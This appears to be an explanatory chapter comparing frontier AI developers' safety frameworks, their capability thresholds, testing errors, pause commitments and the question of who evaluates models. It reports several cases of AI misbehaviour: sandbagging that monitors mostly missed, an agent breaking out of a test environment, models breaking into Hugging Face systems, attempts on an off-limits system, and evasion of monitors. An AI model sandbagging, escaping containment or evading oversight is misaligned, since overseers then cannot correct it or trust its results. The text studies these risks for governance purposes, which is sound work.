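One of Google DeepMind's critical levels for AI research applies when AI has substantially sped up progress compared with historical rates. Another applies when AI can do the work of "any team" of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost. If Heron could do everyone's work at three times the cost, it would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google DeepMind's. It is unclear whether "any team" means at least one team or every team, and a model might be able to do the work of one team a year or two before it could do the work of every team.

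In April 2026, Google DeepMind added two lower "tracked capability levels", one for weapons and one for stealth, to cover harm that is significant but not severe. These are separate from its alert thresholds, which give warning that a model may soon reach a critical level. A model reaches the stealth level when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

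A reviewer at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the earlier warning in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but found its tracked and critical levels vague. For weapons, the two levels differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google DeepMind doesn't explain where one ends and the other begins. The company assesses the remaining risk at both levels, but only the critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. If Heron might help someone carry out an attack that kills 200 people, it is unclear from the framework whether the company must write a safety case.

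### Meta's outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its earlier policy in April 2026, starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For each outcome, Meta's staff and outside experts write scenarios that could lead to it, identify the abilities a model would need, and design tests for those abilities.

One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small group learns enough science to succeed at complex laboratory work. The AI capabilities that would help include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to explain technical material to people without training.

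Meta rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, and requires safeguards before release. It rates a model Critical if developing it further could substantially contribute to any scenario, or if releasing it would uniquely make a scenario possible and no safeguard could deal with the risk.

For loss of control, Meta's two outcomes are failures of the means of control. The first is that Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before release, perhaps because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The second is that Meta can no longer monitor what a model does in use. Meta chose this approach because nobody can list all the harms an uncontrolled system might cause.

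Meta argues that thresholds based on disasters should last longer, because disasters change less than models do. That seems right for the list of dangers, but the tests still measure abilities, and somebody still has to judge what counts as a substantial contribution.

### Red and yellow lines in China

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Its red lines mark intolerable risk, and a developer should suspend development or release of a model that crosses one. Its yellow lines give early warning, and a model that crosses only a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses neither, the developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it.

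The laboratory also tested recent models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red one. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. For biological and chemical weapons, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, and said they would need more detailed threat models to be sure. American developers have also been unable to rule out some dangers.

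### One danger under each policy

All these policies cover biological weapons, so the policies can be compared fairly on that risk. The table shows the lowest threshold for severe harm in each of the four American policies.

| Developer | Who gets the help | What they could make | How much help is too much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | A weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" | No baseline given |
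| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A known threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | The tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Any threat in the company's reference scenarios | Enough for extra expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | A known weapon of medium impact | "Substantially contribute" | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |

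The policies describe quite different people. A civil engineer has the kind of degree Anthropic mentions, but perhaps not the relevant background in OpenAI's definition. Meta classifies attackers by skill, while Google DeepMind classifies them by resources. This Meta outcome therefore covers a rich group of amateurs but not a skilled virologist with no money. Google DeepMind's policy covers the virologist but may not cover the amateurs.

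Suppose Heron's developer runs a trial with biology graduates who have little money. With only the internet, 5 per cent complete an important step in making a virus. With Heron without safeguards, 9 per cent do. Heron has nearly doubled the success rate, yet 91 per cent still fail. Readers could disagree about whether that is "significant" help under Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI's staff would have to decide whether the help was "meaningful". The comparison is also a problem because internet search in 2026 often includes answers written by AI, so the internet group had better tools than anyone had in 2021. Heron's effect against OpenAI's 2021 baseline could therefore be larger than four percentage points. Google DeepMind's staff would need to estimate how many groups with these resources would attempt an attack, since four points could mean severe harm if there were 100 such groups and much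 less if there were one. Meta's staff would have to judge whether the step mattered enough to the whole scenario. Careful people could disagree about the answer under each of these policies.

The policies also differ above this level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each have a separate threshold for new biological weapons, but Google DeepMind has only one critical level for weapons. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model could replace a rare human specialist. OpenAI's also covers a model that could do all the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment, even if the resulting threat is not new.

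### Why developers prefer words

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied more on numbers. The company was supposed to design its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. In 2024 it dropped this buffer because it could not confidently predict what a model would be able to do after such an increase (Anthropic, 2026). It also stopped naming its tests in advance. A test chosen early may miss a new danger or give warning too soon, and Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

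Other developers give similar reasons. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is young. Meta has no fixed set of tests, and it withholds the detailed steps in its scenarios while it decides how much it can safely publish. A precise public threshold for biological weapons could show an attacker which steps matter most.

These are good reasons for not fixing one test score for years. Models have already become too capable for many tests, and a company that kept using an old one might have to treat every new model as dangerous. But thresholds defined in words leave more room for judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company that interprets "significantly" after seeing the results can choose the meaning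 that suits its launch date, perhaps without noticing.

The developers use numbers for some dangers. Anthropic uses its fivefold cost and doubled pace, and OpenAI uses its fifth of the time. Meta describes a scenario in which AI finds software flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find. A company can observe these quantities in its own research or compare them with the work of human professionals. For biological weapons, where nobody can safely observe an attack, none of the four developers states how much extra success is too much.

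A company could meet some of these objections by announcing a trigger score shortly before it runs each test, and replacing the score when the test is no longer useful. For Heron, it might commit to extra safeguards if graduates' success rate rose by more than three percentage points. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could adjust it after seeing the nine per cent.

### How outside graders score the policies

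The December 2025 study scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The policies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A policy that adopted the best practices from all the others would have scored only 52 per cent.

Almost all the companies had failed to state a numerical limit on risk, to specify the abilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks. The first criticism assumes that companies can estimate risks well enough to use a numerical limit, which is doubtful for biology. The other two failures are harder to excuse, because a company can say when it would pause or search for unknown risks without knowing the exact probability of an epidemic.

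The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, an expert panel used 35 indicators covering safety policies, conduct and published research. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five received some form of D. A company can earn credit in the index for good behaviour that its policy doesn't require, whereas the December study graded companies' written policies.

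Both sets of grades are partly out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since rewritten their policies. Only OpenAI's main framework is still the version the graders read. The GovAI reviewer thought Google DeepMind's new version was better overall, because of the tracked levels and stronger security, but still found too little outside accountability. Anthropic's rewrite is harder to grade on the same scale. It added regular public reports on risk, but it separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

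### A shared limit on how far AI can exceed people

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of threshold on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

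Altman and Brockman argue that rules have to be shared because a cautious company may otherwise fall behind. OpenAI said that an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment, that the company had then paused work on its strongest models in September, and that the pause had set it back against its rivals. But Altman and Brockman do not propose a first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

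As a shared measure they backed perplexity, which Pachocki had already proposed and which Constantin reports OpenAI calling its "closest approximation of model IQ". A model reads a passage and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. The less probability it gave to the one that actually follows, the greater its surprise:

surprise in bits = −log₂(probability given to the actual token)

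perplexity = 2 to the power of the average surprise

Suppose Heron gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These correspond to 1, 2 and 3 bits of surprise, an average of 2, so Heron's perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum. For example, developers might agree not to train a model to a perplexity below 3.5 until they had shown that they could monitor it.

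Perplexity scores are comparable only if every company measures surprise over the same unit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with 20 bits of surprise in total, but one company divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 5. The first model averages 2 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 4, and the second averages 4 bits, which gives a perplexity of 16. Companies could correct for this by measuring surprise per letter on an agreed passage that none of them had trained on.

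On 4 December Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He called this kind of score an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he thought a limit based on it would be easy to game, would ignore what models gain from reinforcement learning, and would encourage developers to do more of that training.

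These objections reinforce one another. If the perplexity limit were 3.5, Heron's developer could stop the first stage at 3.6 and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning. Heron would comply with the limit while becoming much better at hacking. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore be a poor replacement for the thresholds in the companies' own policies, though it could help identify early which models need closer study.

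Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, even when they were much worse at almost everything else. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers would need a separate test for that, because a model's perplexity doesn't show whether it can deceive its monitors.

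## What happens when a model reaches a threshold?

Heron's developer has to infer from test results whether Heron has crossed a threshold, and those results can be wrong in either direction. Companies have therefore often had to act while still unsure whether a model had crossed one.

### How the tests go wrong

Weak elicitation can make a model score below its true ability. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, or giving it several attempts and keeping the best answer. The company thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability.

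Safety training can also lower a score, because a model gets no marks for a question it refuses to answer. OpenAI therefore scores its biology tests twice, counting refusals as correct the second time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both scores for four tests of whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. On three of them, the warning level is a score that about one in five experts would beat.

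| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

On the know-how test, Astra falls below the warning level if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes. OpenAI used the higher figures, which put Astra above the warning level on three of the four tests.

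Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI may retire two of those three because models now do so well on them that the scores reveal little. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra got full marks even at its lowest reasoning setting. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different flaw that it remembered. OpenAI suspects that such memories inflated the score, so it built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

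A model that recognises a test may also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should then either find a method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. But testers may not notice the sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly underperform, the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

### When a reassuring result is not enough

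Suppose Heron's safety team thinks, before testing, that there is a 20 per cent chance that Heron has crossed the biology threshold. Their test catches 80 per cent of models that have crossed, and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of those that have not. Among 1,000 models like Heron, the results would be:

| | Test says "above" | Test says "below" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has crossed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
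| Has not crossed | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Heron's result is "below". Of the 760 models with that result, 40 have crossed the threshold, so the chance that Heron has crossed it is still about 5 per cent.

Whether 5 per cent is low enough depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is fifty times as bad as adding a safeguard to a harmless one. If p is the chance that Heron has crossed, the team should add the safeguard when:

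50 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent

Heron should therefore get the safeguard even though it passed the test. This assumes the safeguard prevents all the harm. If it prevented half of it, the cut-off would rise to about 4 per cent, and Heron would still need the safeguard.

A better test could change the decision, but it would have to catch about 93 per cent of crossings. The team could also run a second test as good as the first. Another "below" result would lower the chance to about 1.2 per cent, provided the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If Heron scored badly on both because it refused the same kinds of question, the second result would add very little.

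The decision also depends on the prior estimate. If the team had started at 5 per cent, one "below" result would have justified leaving the safeguard off. If the prior is above roughly 8 per cent, no result from this test can justify leaving it off. Developers in this position say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, and they add the safeguards without waiting for proof that the model has it.

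The rule works best when acting does little harm. If the only adequate response is a long pause, and a miss is just five times as bad as a needless pause, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 per cent. Heron's 5 per cent would no longer justify acting, but an "above" result, which implies a 67 per cent chance, still would.

### Two precautions about biology

Anthropic's policy originally grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check what users type and what the model writes and block help with chemical and biological weapons. They also included stronger security against theft of the model's weights. That same month, the company narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only the most capable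 ones working for a state.

Anthropic explained in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

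OpenAI followed a similar course. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards and more outside expertise. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, as its first High model in biology, again without definitive evidence that the agent would help a novice. More than a year later, when OpenAI gave Astra a High rating, it still described the rating as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change its mind.

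Both companies acted under uncertainty and could do so without holding back their models. Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. These cases are good evidence that a threshold can get a company to build a filter, but they don't show what a company would do if it had to hold back a model.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the research threshold

Anthropic's policy at the start of 2026 set a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have to write a case identifying the main ways a model with goals of its own could do harm and explaining how the company had reduced those risks.

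On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Ruling out a crossing had become harder and more subjective, so the company did not rely on that judgement alone. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it now published one for Opus 4.6. An unneeded report does less harm than a missed danger, so on the reasoning above Anthropic was right to write one, even if it was fairly sure of its decision.

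Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with one that required a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which had been the test for a higher level under the old policy. The company also no longer promised to write the same kind of case when a model reached the threshold. Anthropic had reasons for rewriting the whole policy, but the change removed the old threshold before any model had officially crossed it, while the company was struggling to rule out that one had.

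### Astra, from warning to release

Astra is the only model in these cases that a developer has placed at its highest level of danger. In early August 2026, OpenAI tested it during development and found large gains in coding and hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted and protected its weights more heavily, monitored it for risky actions, and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet the new security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

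OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and much of the work with Astra had yet to resume. OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Applying the "cannot rule out" rule to individual tasks, it expected staff to pause an activity if they received a top-priority alert and could not establish within 30 minutes that it was false.

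Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any of its development because of safety concerns. It is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's response was due to the threshold. Other OpenAI models had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems in July, and OpenAI later wrote that it paused training for two weeks after that incident to secure its training systems. The finding about Astra led to stricter controls and delayed the release. Without the incident, OpenAI might have paused less of its work.

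The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra had reached the Critical level. The most direct evidence came from trials in which experts gave Astra a target and supervised it for safety, but offered no ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and took control of the computer running it after 29 hours. That copy of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also broke through the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

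OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended systems, but the published expert trials covered only one browser and one operating system, and an outside tester had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited this limited evidence to argue that the model was below the threshold, so it deserves some credit for calling the model Critical. But it had already prepared its safeguards by then, and the classification did not stop the release.

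Astra went on sale two days later. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced hacking work, and OpenAI planned to extend this to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With that access, Astra completed 92 per cent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, compared with 2.4 per cent under the standard safeguards.

### How safe was safe enough?

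OpenAI's safeguards for Astra had to stop criminals from misusing it and stop it from causing damage by itself. To test the protection against criminals, OpenAI used prompts designed to trick a model into helping with an attack. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each prompt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried ten would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Protection therefore depends heavily on the other safeguards, including classifiers that block answers and systems that restrict suspicious accounts.

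To test the risk from the model itself, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises with an off-limits system within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into that system in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. OpenAI released Astra mainly because it seemed more willing to respect limits. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on behaviour in tests, and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be being tested.

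The framework gave little guidance on whether all this was enough. At the Critical level, OpenAI had promised in 2025 to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It did not say what those safeguards would be, how sure it had to be that they worked, or whether the halt covered all training. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written soon after the framework appeared, pointed out that the response to Critical was missing. It also objected that even at High, the safeguards only had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could mean almost anything. OpenAI used the same phrase when it cleared Astra for release.

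It is therefore hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August under stricter controls. If "cannot rule out" counted as reaching the threshold, the plain meaning of "halt" would seem to forbid that work until the new standard existed. If only the judgement of 1 September counted, OpenAI had already written the standard and did not have to halt anything. The company wrote the standard with a nearly finished model waiting for release, and its own leaders then decided that Astra met it. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework.

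OpenAI's original 2023 framework had a clearer limit. A model could be developed further only if its risk was High or lower after safeguards, and released only if that risk was Medium or lower. The limit still depended on OpenAI's own scoring, but the company could not continue developing a model that stayed at Critical just by writing new standards for it.

### What if a rival goes first?

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. According to Fortune (2025), the company could consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under this clause, which OpenAI calls "marginal risk", any adjustment must not add meaningfully to the overall danger, OpenAI must disclose it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

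Suppose Heron's safeguards block 90 per cent of the help that an attacker wants, and a rival sells an equally capable model that blocks only 50 per cent. Under a similar clause, Heron's developer might weaken its safeguards to block 55 per cent. Heron would give attackers 4.5 times as much help as before. If every attacker would have used the rival's model anyway, the total danger would hardly change. If some would have stayed with Heron despite the stronger safeguards, perhaps because they already paid for it, the danger would rise.

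The clause lets a company become almost as careless as the least careful company in the industry, but no more careless than that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the clause because a company that can admit to lowering its safeguards has less reason to pretend that they are adequate. But the paper did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, and outsiders could check whether it did only if OpenAI shared enough evidence. In its public case for releasing Astra, OpenAI argued that Astra's own safeguards were good enough and did not rely on a rival's behaviour.

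Anthropic's early policies contained a similar exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, traces how it broadened. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version applied whenever another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used this exception, it would also have to press the US government to regulate.

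### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it could not build those safeguards in time, it would have to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language. Anthropic still promised to keep its ASL-3 protections and to make a serious effort to match any rival that had better protections at a similar cost. It moved its more demanding goals, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, into its recommendations for the industry. In an April update, Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best.

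Anthropic's main argument was that one company can't keep the risk low by itself. If it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would lead the field, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research or influence policy.

The argument depends on how much that influence reduces the risk from rivals. Suppose Heron's developer adds 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and three less careful rivals add 2 points each, for a total of about 7. If the developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6. But suppose the rivals have been copying its safety research, and each would add 2.5 points without it. The pause then raises the total to 7.5. If each would add only 2.1, the total falls to 6.3, and pausing is safer. Pausing and continuing are equally risky if losing the research adds a third of a point to each rival's risk. Nobody has measured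 this effect, and the company estimating it earns money by continuing.

Anthropic also cited a lack of clear evidence. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the results would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models reached a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could neither dismiss the danger nor prove it. This uncertainty was enough to justify a filter, but it made a weak public case for more demanding measures. Meanwhile, governments were paying more attention to competition and economic growth than to safety.

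### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of keeping its promise while that was easy and withdrawing it when competition was about to make it hard to keep. One said that the company's employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. Others said that people had chosen jobs because of it. They also argued that a commitment to pause does not really bind a company that can rewrite it when the time comes to pause.

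Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and had helped devise this kind of policy in 2023, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the original that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he conceded that the original could easily be taken as a firm promise, and wished it had not given that impression. He said the policies were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give governments something to build rules on, and that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal.

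Karnofsky thinks a commitment works when it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's promise to make its models resist attempts to extract weapons advice got many separate teams to cooperate, and he doubts they would have done so without it. But for the next thresholds, people understood the policy to require protection against thieves backed by governments, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that protection in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

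He thought that this distorted the company's judgement, because staff who knew that a finding could force a pause had a reason not to make it. He still thinks that a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, but he does not think anyone can define those circumstances well enough in advance. He argued that a company that stopped on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

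Karnofsky's account supports part of the critics' charge, since Anthropic removed the promise when it expected the promise to apply fairly soon. But the account also gives a good reason for removing it openly and early. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to see it as better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they warned that the company now has less to lose if it releases a model with inadequate safeguards, and that other developers may weaken their own promises without adopting the new public risk reports.

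OpenAI's pause six months later showed that a leading developer could stop some training for two weeks while its rivals carried on. Anthropic did not join. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Two weeks is far short of the years Karnofsky had in mind, so it remains unclear whether a company would keep a promise if that meant losing its place at the frontier.

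Williams and Freund suggested some less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made, such as requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the board and a separate group of trustees must approve a risk report only if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly by comparing its model's risk with what already exists. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Neither policy lets anyone outside the company stop a release.

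## Who should evaluate: the developer, the government or a third party?

So far, the staff of Heron's developer have written the tests, run them and decided what the results mean. They may be honest, but people outside the company cannot tell whether they reported "below the threshold" because the evidence supported it or because it suited the company.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares four kinds of evaluator: the developer, a private evaluator that the developer hires, a private evaluator that a public body appoints, and the public body itself. Independent researchers, such as academics and journalists, are a fifth kind.

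| Evaluator | Independence | Competence | Access | Capacity | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low, since it profits from release | Knows the model best, but may know little about epidemics or elections | Complete | Large at rich companies | Keeps them, including bad results |
| Evaluator that the developer hires | Doubtful, since it wants the next contract | Specialised | Whatever the contract allows | Grows quickly with demand | The contract may restrict publication |
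| Evaluator that a public body appoints | Fairly high, unless it also sells the developer advice | Specialised | Depends on the public body's powers | Grows more slowly, because of tendering | Staff may need security clearance |
| Government | High towards the developer, lower towards ministers | Strong on weapons, but has to recruit AI engineers | Can be a legal right | Slow to grow | Best placed to handle classified material |
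| Independent researchers | High, unless they rely on the developer's money | Varied | Often only the public product | Small and irregular | Rarely cleared, but free to publish |

These are tendencies, and each kind of evaluator has failed in practice. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. It also describes an audit of HireVue, a hiring software company that hired the auditor and controlled the audit's publication. People ended up with conflicting accounts of what the auditor had found.

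Government testers have missed things too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition systems, but for years it did not measure whether they worked equally well for different groups. After outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades, the institute measured this and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The institute had skilled staff and no products to sell, but it had still left the question out, which is a good reason to let people with other concerns test the same systems.

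### Three jobs that different people can do

Stein and colleagues divide an audit, which for them includes tests and other checks, into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Different organisations can do these three tasks. To evaluate Heron, government biologists could write 200 questions and keep them secret, the developer's engineers could put the questions to it, and an outside panel could mark the answers and decide whether Heron had crossed the threshold.

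A biased evaluator can skew the evaluation at any of these stages. Whoever designs the test can leave out the hard part of making a virus. Whoever runs it can put too little effort into elicitation, so that Heron solves 20 per cent of the exercises when it could solve 45. Whoever judges the result can decide that a rise in novices' success rate from 5 to 9 per cent is not "significant".

Medicines regulators mostly judge evidence that others collect. A drug company pays for and runs the trials of its own drug, and officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine the data and decide whether the company may sell the drug. That saves the FDA from running thousands of trials. It works partly because inspectors can check the patient records from a trial. Weak elicitation is much harder to detect from records, because a log of Heron failing an exercise looks the same whether Heron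 lacked the ability or the testers didn't try hard enough. So for dangerous capabilities, an outsider probably needs to collect some of the evidence as well as judge it.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who controls the computers, money and model access that a test needs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. In twelve African evaluation projects that the paper examines, teams that designed a test without controlling its resources had partial independence at most.

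A well-known evaluator in London or San Francisco could also be vulnerable if it runs its tests on free credits from Heron's developer, because the developer can end them after an unwelcome report. Adan and colleagues therefore ask whether an evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the result and keep operating without anyone else's approval.

### What nine other regimes do

Stein and colleagues looked at nine existing regimes to work out who should do which job for AI. They started with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure, kept those where companies were filing patents especially fast, and picked a typical product or security system in each. Eight of the regimes are American, and the ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

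They rated each regime low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on up to seven factors. Four make up what they call criticality: how badly a failure could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the necessary skills and public concern. They had to use rough substitutes for most of these, such as salaries for the rarity of skills and Google News results for public concern.

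| Regime | Average rating | Jobs in which a public body takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 | All three |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Developing the rules |
| Ratings of financial securities | 1.50 | Developing the rules |
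| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing the rules |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing the rules |

Governments do more of the work where the ratings are higher. From this pattern the researchers derive three steps for deciding who should carry out an audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If it is critical, the evaluator has to be independent of the company, which means a public body or someone it appoints.
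2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could soon acquire them. This counts for more when the audit is less critical or there are a great many audits to do.
3. Choose the kind of evaluator whose strengths fit the answers.

A test of whether an unrestricted Heron can help make a virus is classed as critical because the harm could be enormous, there is no standard method, and the results could help an attacker. Testers may also need to study the model's internal workings (white-box access), or at least have more access than customers do (grey-box access). Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in such tests, working with outside specialists and the developer's senior staff.

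They would leave checks of a company's governance and most of its security to private auditors under public oversight, because auditors in other industries already know how to do such checks. For example, an accountant can compare Heron's release records with the company's policy without any knowledge of viruses. Private firms could also run simpler tests that need only the model's answers.

The ratings give less guidance than the recommendations suggest. Stein and colleagues rate advanced AI anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be and how many companies make it. The low end is below the rating for power grids, and the high end is above the rating for nuclear plants. Someone who thinks AI risks are modest could use the same three steps to justify leaving nearly everything to private firms.

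### How many people would a government need?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body overseeing AI in a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds of staff for this work. They got there partly by scaling up from other industries. For aviation, they counted 1,822 FAA staff doing this kind of work in an industry with about $63 billion in yearly revenue, and applied the same ratio to an American AI industry then worth $25 billion:

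1,822 ÷ 63 × 25 = about 720 people

The same method gave 100 to 200 officials using the ratio for medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 using the ratio for nuclear cybersecurity. The nuclear estimate is so high because the field's actual officials, only about 40 people, oversee a tiny industry. Revenue is also a strange guide to how much testing is needed. If AI revenue quadrupled while the number of leading models stayed the same, the aviation ratio would imply a need for about 2,900 people to do much the same job.

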